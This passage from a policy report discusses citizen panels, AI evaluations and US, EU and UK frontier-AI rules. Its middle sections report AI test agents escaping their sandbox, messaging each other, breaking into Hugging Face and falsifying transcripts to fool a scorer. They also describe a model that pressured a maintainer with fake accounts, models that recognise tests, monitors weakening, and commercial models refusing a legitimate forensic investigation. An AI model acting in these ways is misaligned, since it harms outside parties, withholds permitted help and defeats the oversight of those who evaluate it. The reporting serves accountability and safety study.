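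Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public version showed less social bias. In 2024 the company added a principle on disability rights, drawn from this work, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it did not adopt the public constitution as a whole. Participants never met or questioned experts, so the exercise was closer to an open-ended poll than a citizens' panel.

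OpenAI paid for similar experiments that year. In one, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), participants learned about an issue before discussing it online, and the organisers used GPT-4 to help turn their views into draft policies.

The most recent large panel finished in Brussels on 22 November 2026. The European Commission had sent recruiters door to door in randomly selected places, and about 150 people from all 27 EU countries were then chosen by lot from the residents who were interested. They met for three weekends, one of them online, to discuss how to make democracy more resilient, and gave the Commission 23 recommendations, The Brussels Times reported. AI was one of many topics, along with media literacy, social inequality and preparing for crises. The recommendations on technology concern reliable information and safer online spaces.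 The Commission said the panel's proposals would inform its work but did not promise to adopt any of them.

### Principles instead of thresholds

None of these panels set a risk threshold or an enforceable safety requirement for frontier models. The agents forum perhaps came closest by supporting user approval, which a developer could build into a product and an inspector could check. The Belgian panel's request about deepfakes would have triggered stricter legal duties, but deepfakes are a harm that people already encounter. No panel discussed how likely a catastrophe would have to be before a company had to delay a release.

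This is probably due more to the organisers' questions than to the citizens. The Cambridge board on gene splicing had a narrow question and a city council waiting for its answer, and it produced detailed rules. Organisers could ask an AI panel an equally narrow question, such as how many months of delay it would accept to halve a stated risk. Like the imagined parliament, the panel would also have to decide what to do when specialists disagreed about the risk.

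### A council to choose model constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the law and policy writer Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to train any models they sold to the federal government on one of the three.

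AI developers, universities, non-profit groups and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could all submit constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would check the submissions for gaps and risks and test how models trained on each constitution behaved. It could also recall the council early if AI capabilities changed.

The council's main attraction is its financial leverage. Most panels can only make requests, but a company that ignored this one would lose federal contracts, and Frazier expects that few would accept that. He also thinks that other large customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, sees such a council as a way to move from public input to public oversight.

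Frazier concedes that the plan may have fatal flaws, and some problems are easy to see. Experts from government and industry would write the training materials, so the companies under review would help teach their reviewers. The council could select constitutions but not draft them, and most serious submissions would probably come from the companies. Each company could choose from three constitutions and take whichever required the least change.

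A constitution is also a poor substitute for a threshold. It describes how a model should behave, and the council would have no say over how much risk is acceptable or which evaluations a model must pass. Models do not always do what their developers want, as OpenAI found before it called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The condition would also apply only to models sold to the government, not to the more capable ones that companies keep for internal use.

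A council with the same members and financial lever could decide something closer to safety, such as which draft risk thresholds to adopt or how independent an auditor must be before the government accepts its report. CAISI's staff would still have to turn the choice into tests, as in Christiano's division between aims and means, but a company would find it harder to meet the council's requirements with a well-written document.

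### Briefings, small numbers and advice that officials can ignore

Whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence over a panel, especially when the hazard is hidden. In another deliberative poll with a control group, participants became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific uses, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. That may have been a sensible response to good information, but a briefing about accidents might have made them less supportive.

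Organisers can reduce this influence by having rival experts approve the briefing, as the Maryland researchers did, and by letting members call their own witnesses. Neither step helps if no witness mentions an important danger. A more demanding check would be to run two panels on the same question, with briefings written by opposing sides. Similar conclusions would mean the briefing matters less than critics fear, while different ones would show lawmakers that the advice depended on it.

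Panels are also small, typically with 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *Position*). A purely random panel of 60 has about a 30% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If 55% of Americans preferred a strict constitution to a lenient one, a random council of 100 would still have about a 13% chance of a majority for the lenient one. A second draw can balance age or education, but it cannot correct for other differences between people who accept an invitation and those who ignore it. In Belgium, about 93% of invitations were not accepted, and people with no more than primary education held 3% of the seats instead of the intended 7%.

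Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI could let many more people deliberate by translating, moderating and summarising their discussions, but warn that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. The Belgian organisers tried AI summaries of some sessions and found that they largely matched the facilitators' notes, with a few details missing. If a panel on AI rules used an AI company's model to summarise its discussions, the model would select which of the public's complaints about AI companies to include, so human facilitators would need to check the summaries.

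Officials can ignore even good advice from a panel. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare included deliberative research in its evidence, alongside polls, surveys and submissions from industry, so readers may struggle to tell how much the citizens' views influenced its conclusions. A law could at least require the government to respond publicly to each recommendation and explain any rejection.

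Ireland has gone further. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen members recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum the following year. Most of those voters had thought about abortion for years. In a referendum on an AI risk threshold, voters would have to judge a probability that most had never considered, and many would probably ask a chatbot for advice during the campaign.

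## What incidents and tests reveal about AI systems

Voters or panel members who had to set a risk threshold for AI could use past incidents and test results as direct evidence. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for developers. This event provided both kinds of evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

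OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see how much the models could do. Two models took part in the break-in. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with its safeguards on.

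The agents were trying to pass an evaluation of 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of them, and some may have been impossible. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI had not intended. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed. Agents were more likely to join these exchanges when OpenAI let them work for longer.

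The dates in OpenAI's technical report and in Hugging Face's own notice make it possible to work out who knew what at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first file to an internal OpenAI service that they share | OpenAI lists no alert |
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another there | OpenAI lists no alert |
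| 26 May | Agents reach the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended | Around this time, one OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff, who advise that there is no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders look into an outage and find that agents have taken control of the shared service | Responders, though their leaders do not realise that agents are communicating |
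| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations after repairs | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unidentified AI agent attacked it | The public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | Nobody at OpenAI has made the connection |
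| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting the evaluation down | OpenAI, which still sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July, all before the break-in. On 27 June they identified the right evaluation but misjudged how serious the activity was. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed, which reads the reasoning models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

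Hugging Face found the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-based system for spotting unusual activity flagged it, and the company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

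Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but readers could not yet learn whose agent it was. OpenAI came forward the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July, and that the company promised a technical report a day later without giving a date. By then, AI executives were calling for more detail. On 28 July Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI's update, Fortune noted, consisted of seven bullet points. The full timeline came out 36 days after OpenAI's first statement.

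Early accounts also understated how long the problem had lasted. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. According to the later technical report, nearly eight weeks had passed since agents first reached the internet.

Hugging Face discovered the attack it had suffered, OpenAI explained it, and citizens saw nothing for themselves. This arrangement is fragile, because Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security team, and a hospital or town council might have missed the same attack or blamed human criminals. The explanation also depended partly on OpenAI following up its own alert and contacting Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems and might eventually have worked out the cause, but it had not done so by 20 July.

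The incident also shows how some obvious safety requirements would fall short. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the research model. A legal reporting deadline that ran from an incident's discovery would have started late, because OpenAI's staff looked at the evidence on 27 June and did not recognise that an incident had occurred.

### Similar cases elsewhere

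Other developers soon confirmed cases of their own. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and a fourth by 9 September. In all four, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Companies may have looked harder for such cases after July, so these disclosures are poor evidence of how often such cases happen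 or whether they are becoming more common.

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests of seven models, and investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, described by AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of an alert and found no harm to outside parties.

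AISI is a government body with no product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot explain its incident. The testing itself created the danger, because measuring the worst a model can do means giving it difficult goals and removing some of its safeguards. An air monitor carries no comparable risk. Governments that require more evaluations of dangerous abilities would also need to require secure places to run them.

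### How much an evaluation can measure

Evaluations are better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. A model that breaks into a simulated company network has that ability, but one that fails may have had too little time or the wrong tools.

Even a clear success on a test does not show what would happen outside it, which is part of what Bengio and colleagues mean by the evaluation gap. In spring 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and the model completed it in six of ten attempts. AISI cautioned that its evidence did not show how well such abilities would work against real companies' defended systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Two months later OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) took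 the incident as a sign that the abilities measured by tests like AISI's apply in real settings.

One widely used measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. It works roughly as follows:

1. People attempt a large set of tasks, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

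A model with a two-hour time horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares that person to a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do half of all two-hour jobs.

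The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, publicly available models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Taken literally, METR's figure of 27 hours would imply a success rate far above half on such short tasks. Both figures can be right, because METR chose tasks that it could check, while OpenAI counted ordinary work, in which the goal may be vague and the software may break. OpenAI's staff also know their projects well, so a task that takes them two hours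 may take a newcomer much longer. The agents' success rate also varied widely by type of task, with 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% for those that involved writing one specialised kind of code.

Measurements become less precise as models improve. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even under a cap on how much text they could process. AISI expected that without the cap, the success rate would be too high to calculate a reliable time horizon. METR had a similar problem in the spring, when its estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If a law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether it covered that model.

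Forecasts based on the tests have also gone out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models did much better than would be expected even from that faster trend.

Evaluators can write longer tasks, as METR did for its November update, but some abilities are hard to score however long the task is. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics problems by checking its answers automatically, but automatic checking is much harder for work that calls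 for judgement. For now this is a problem for oversight, because good evaluations are scarce and models that could write them would help to supply more.

### Models that recognise a test

News reports tend to present two kinds of evaluation side by side. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations examine whether it stays within the limits people have set. Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for alignment evaluations, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would pass them and then misbehave in use.

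In December 2026 AISI published results from its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This does not show that the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently as a result, but it makes a good result much harder to interpret.

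Suppose that testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model never breaks a rule. If it behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of rule-breaking is below about 0.3%. Now suppose that the model suspects a test in 960 of the scenarios and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 results are informative, and they are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. For a model that carries out a million tasks a day, this raises the upper bound from about 3,000 violations a day to about 70,000. Running more scenarios would lower the bound slowly, because only one in 25 would be informative.

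Watching models while they do real work is the AI equivalent of testing Volkswagen's cars on the road. Developers increasingly do this by having a second model read the first one's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. The 96% figure, for example, depends on the model writing down its suspicions, so a lower figure for a future model could mean that it suspects less or that it reveals less.

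It can also be dangerous for an AI system to mistake the real world for a test. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 found strong evidence that it was dealing with the real internet and wrote that this seemed the more likely explanation, but then concluded that the software developers it was targeting were part of the exercise.

To find out how typical this was, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran the model through it again. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

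Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the developer argues that the model had detected that nothing was at stake. They found that a model that will do harm in a simulation can misclassify a real situation as a simulation, which is a good reason to follow their recommendation. Members of a citizens' panel could apply the same rule without technical training. If the model identified the situation as a likely test, a bad result should still worry them, and a good result should reassure them less.

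### What examiners see from the inside

Outsiders can test any model on sale, but many important facts are held inside the companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined models and unpublished information that developers agreed to share. METR judged it plausible that agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The earliest agent activity in OpenAI's timeline began a few weeks after the period METR assessed.

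Access of this kind improved the public account of the Hugging Face incident. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than a thousand transcripts, step-by-step records of what each agent did. They estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

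Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had stated in July that its models broke in to obtain the solutions to the test. Learning to fool the scorer undermines the method people use to judge agents, not just the result of one test. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. The agents seem to have been trying to deceive the automated scorer, not human readers.

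OpenAI set limits on the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that METR took no payment, but that OpenAI could redact unpublished information and defined the period in scope. The investigation did not cover the earlier episodes in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR avoids the problem of the auditors in Gujarat, who depended on the factories for their fees, but it still depends on companies to let it in.

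In October 2026 METR reported that outside researchers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Nobody could have found these gaps from published documents alone.

METR's review of Anthropic shows what reviewers can learn from access to a company and how little of that may reach the public. Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In August 2026 the company reported that it did not believe it had reached the threshold, and it gave METR 11 weeks to check. METR saw internal test scores, including those of three unreleased models better than any on the market, and interviewed the people who build them.

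Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) The twofold estimate is close to Anthropic's threshold, and the range extends well to either side of it.

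Readers can't check how METR arrived at these numbers because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a more serious reason for secrecy than most polluters have, since a published sulphur dioxide reading doesn't help a rival factory. Readers can at least learn that redactions took place and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, because METR had secured the right to disclose both. Rodriguez observed that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. A government could reduce that reliance by having its own specialists read the redacted evidence in confidence, but citizens would still have to trust someone, for the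 reasons that Goldman and Anderson examined.

### Pollution and AI compared

Measuring pollution and publishing the results made governments and companies behave better in several of the studies described earlier. Whether the same would happen with AI depends on how similar the two problems are.

| Feature | Air pollution | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to measure | A physical amount, such as micrograms per cubic metre | Test scores and task lengths, with no common unit of danger |
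| Link from dose to harm | Decades of health studies | No agreed way to turn a score into a probability of harm |
| Control of the instrument | Outsiders can sample the air without a factory's permission | Outsiders need permission to examine unreleased models |
| Reaction to measurement | A particle is the same whether or not anyone measures it | A model may recognise a test and behave differently |
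| Pace of change | The same pollutants for decades | Time horizons that double about every 3.6 months |

The biggest differences between AI risk and air pollution are that AI risk has no physical quantity to measure and no known link from dose to harm, and these two gaps reinforce each other. Doctors can estimate how many more people will die if a city's fine-particle reading doubles, but nobody can estimate how many more will be harmed if a model's time horizon doubles, because the extra ability might be used to develop medicines, to commit fraud or for very little.

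Fine particles are also invisible, and it took a long time to measure them as a pollutant. Londoners in 1952 had no figure for them. Some AI harms could become measurable just as gradually. AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, about one in twelve, and another tester could repeat the exercise to see whether that rate falls. This approach works for failures that happen often enough to count. It can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, which is the kind of risk a parliament would be limiting if it chose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million.

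Companies have much more control over who can test their internal models than over who can test released ones, which METR and others can test without permission. Outsiders can also measure harm that spreads beyond a company, as they did with CFC-11, and Hugging Face was able to use its own records to reconstruct much of what OpenAI's agents had done. But if a model cheats or deceives inside a company without touching anyone else's systems, outsiders cannot collect evidence of it.

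Particles do not react to being measured, but the people who emit them can change their behavior for an inspector, and some did, as in the Volkswagen case, the Gujarat audits and the American cities whose air was worse on unmonitored days. Regulators therefore have long experience with hazards that change when somebody is looking. Their remedies included surprise checks and second instruments, both of which have counterparts in AI. AI also adds a new difficulty. Volkswagen's engineers could eventually explain why their cars behaved differently on the road, but when a model behaves differently in a test, it may be that nobody intended the difference and nobody can explain it.

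AI is also easier to investigate than smoke in some ways. A factory's emissions on a given night are gone by morning, but AI agents can leave detailed logs. OpenAI could list events from weeks earlier to the minute. Researchers can also rerun a model through the same situation hundreds of times with small changes, as Järviniemi and colleagues did in their simulations, whereas nobody can rerun the London smog without the coal fires. But logs are useful only if someone reads them, and OpenAI held records of its agents' activity from 20 April without seeing their significance until July. The logs also belong to the developer, and the falsified transcripts show that agents may learn to alter them.

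AI changes much faster than smoke pollution did, and this is the hardest difference for a legislature to deal with. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. Parliament could take three and a half years over the Clean Air Act because smoke in 1956 was much the same as in 1952. A limit defined by an outcome would last longer than one defined by a score on today's tests, which could be out of date before it came into force. For example, a rule that developers must keep the models they test out of other people's computer systems would have made as much sense in 2024 as it did in July 2026, and the affected company could tell when a developer had broken it.

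## Safety requirements that governments have set

The three American state laws on frontier models, in California, New York and Illinois, require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to state officials. None of them requires developers to keep their models out of other people's computer systems. The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local noted in September 2026, so these state laws are the main binding rules on frontier models in the country where most such models are made.

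### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two states copied most of its definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do this many, so developers use many thousands of chips at once. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

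A large developer must publish a framework that covers topics including how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what precautions it then takes, and how it manages models used only internally. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It can leave out trade secrets and anything that would harm security, but it must explain what kind of information is missing and why. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

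Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it is close to California's law but gives developers much less time to report an incident. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. The table gives the main differences. The finer details for Illinois come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version legislators considered before the governor signed it.

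| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, on the same basis as New York |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
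| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three states, a developer must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, and New York can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to register, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The table shows larger New York fines, as listed by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. These are still small for large developers, since $1 million is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as one.

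The three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

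This definition is only half of a risk threshold, because legislators have chosen the size of the event but not the probability they will accept. Each developer sets its own thresholds and describes them in its framework. A company could write that it accepts a 1 in 100 chance of such an event each year, and nothing in SB 53's list of duties would clearly forbid this as long as the company published the figure and kept to it.

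California and Illinois also bar cities from making their own rules on these risks. The Cambridge city council, which wrote a gene-splicing ordinance in 1977, could not write one for frontier models if it were in either state. The ban is reasonable because a developer could hardly follow a different rule in every town, but it excludes the level of government where residents had the most direct influence.

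### Limits that dropped out of the laws

Legislators in California and New York passed bills that went further. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have made frontier developers determine whether their products could lead to mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, according to Mission Local. It would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it.

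Newsom objected in his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". The law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models, so it has the same problem.

New York's original bill came closest to setting a real limit. According to the legislative tracking firm MultiState, it would have barred developers from releasing a model if they determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of about 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced that bill, requires developers to publish and report but drops the ban. The original ban depended on the developer's own judgement of what was unreasonable, but a court or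 regulator could have questioned that judgement afterwards.

California's final law also lost an audit requirement. An expert working group that Newsom set up after the veto recommended outside assessments, and a legislative committee then added yearly audits from 2030, leaving time for enough auditors to enter the market (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysis of *SB 53*). Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

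Legislators proposed a limit in New York and strict duties in California, but lost them in bargaining with governors and companies. This suggests that elected representatives can understand hidden hazards well enough to propose limits on them. They lost more for lack of political power than for lack of knowledge, although the doubts about "hypothetical" risks show that uncertainty gave opponents a useful argument.

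### Europe, the White House and Britain

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American state laws. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of the American one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which none of the state laws allows an American official to do.

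Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office safety frameworks that meet specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Each developer still proposes what level of risk is acceptable, but an official with enforcement powers reads the proposal and can object. This is the closest thing to a public risk limit now in force, though it is not yet clear how strictly the Commission will apply it.

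In July 2026 the EU postponed another part of the Act, its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. People who encounter AI mainly through a recruiter's or lender's decision will therefore wait longer for protection than people worried about catastrophe, although participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments ranked catastrophe as the lesser worry.

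In Washington the main agreement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report. "Super intelligence" here is simply the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Each company promises four things:

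1. controls that monitor its models during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports.

The accord also includes a plain rule that the state laws lack, which is that each company should see to it that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The quotation comes from *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, that quotes the document at length. Voters could understand the rule, and victims could often tell when a company had broken it. But the accord has no penalty, and it leaves the companies to work out standards together. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized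 the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law later might make sense. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If they do, Americans will have outside checks on the largest developers a year before the Illinois audits begin, but the companies will be free to end those checks.

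Britain has no dedicated AI law. MPs and peers have called for one, and a parliamentary committee repeated the call in September 2026, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first. His reasoning has some merit, because a British rule would not bind a model built and used in California. But British voters will have no domestic limit to debate, amend or enforce while governments negotiate.

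### The July 2026 break-in under each set of rules

Only one of the three state laws was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The threshold is high because of how the states define a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions, all of which have to hold:

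1. *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring.* This was arguable in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. *It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.* KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the condition was arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment and not an attack on a real company. The wording of the statute favours their reading.
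3. *The way it did so showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and far from $1 billion.

In late August, after Snow had spoken, the outside investigators reported the falsified transcripts, which strengthened the case on the first condition. A lawyer could still dispute whether deceiving an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer, and the third condition would still be in doubt.

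If the incident had counted and every set of rules had already been in force, the deadlines below would have run from 20 July, when the two companies matched their evidence.

| Rules | Would they cover the break-in? | Deadline | Who would be told | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, according to state officials | 4 August | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous, combined figures in a yearly report from January 2027 |
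| New York | Doubtful, as the definition is the same | 23 July | Department of Financial Services | A similar report from January 2028 |
| Illinois | Doubtful, as the definition is the same | 23 July | Emergency agency and attorney general | A similar report by January 2029 |
| EU code of practice | Probably, at least for the model already on sale | 25 July | AI Office | Nothing automatically |
| White House accord | It sets no duty to report | None | Nobody | Nothing |

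Citizens found out about the break-in only because the two companies chose to disclose it. They would not have learned of it by name under any of the rules. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites companies to submit them confidentially. Officials may share a report with other parts of government.

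Companies do not always disclose AI incidents voluntarily. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. California's SB 53 did not cover that incident.

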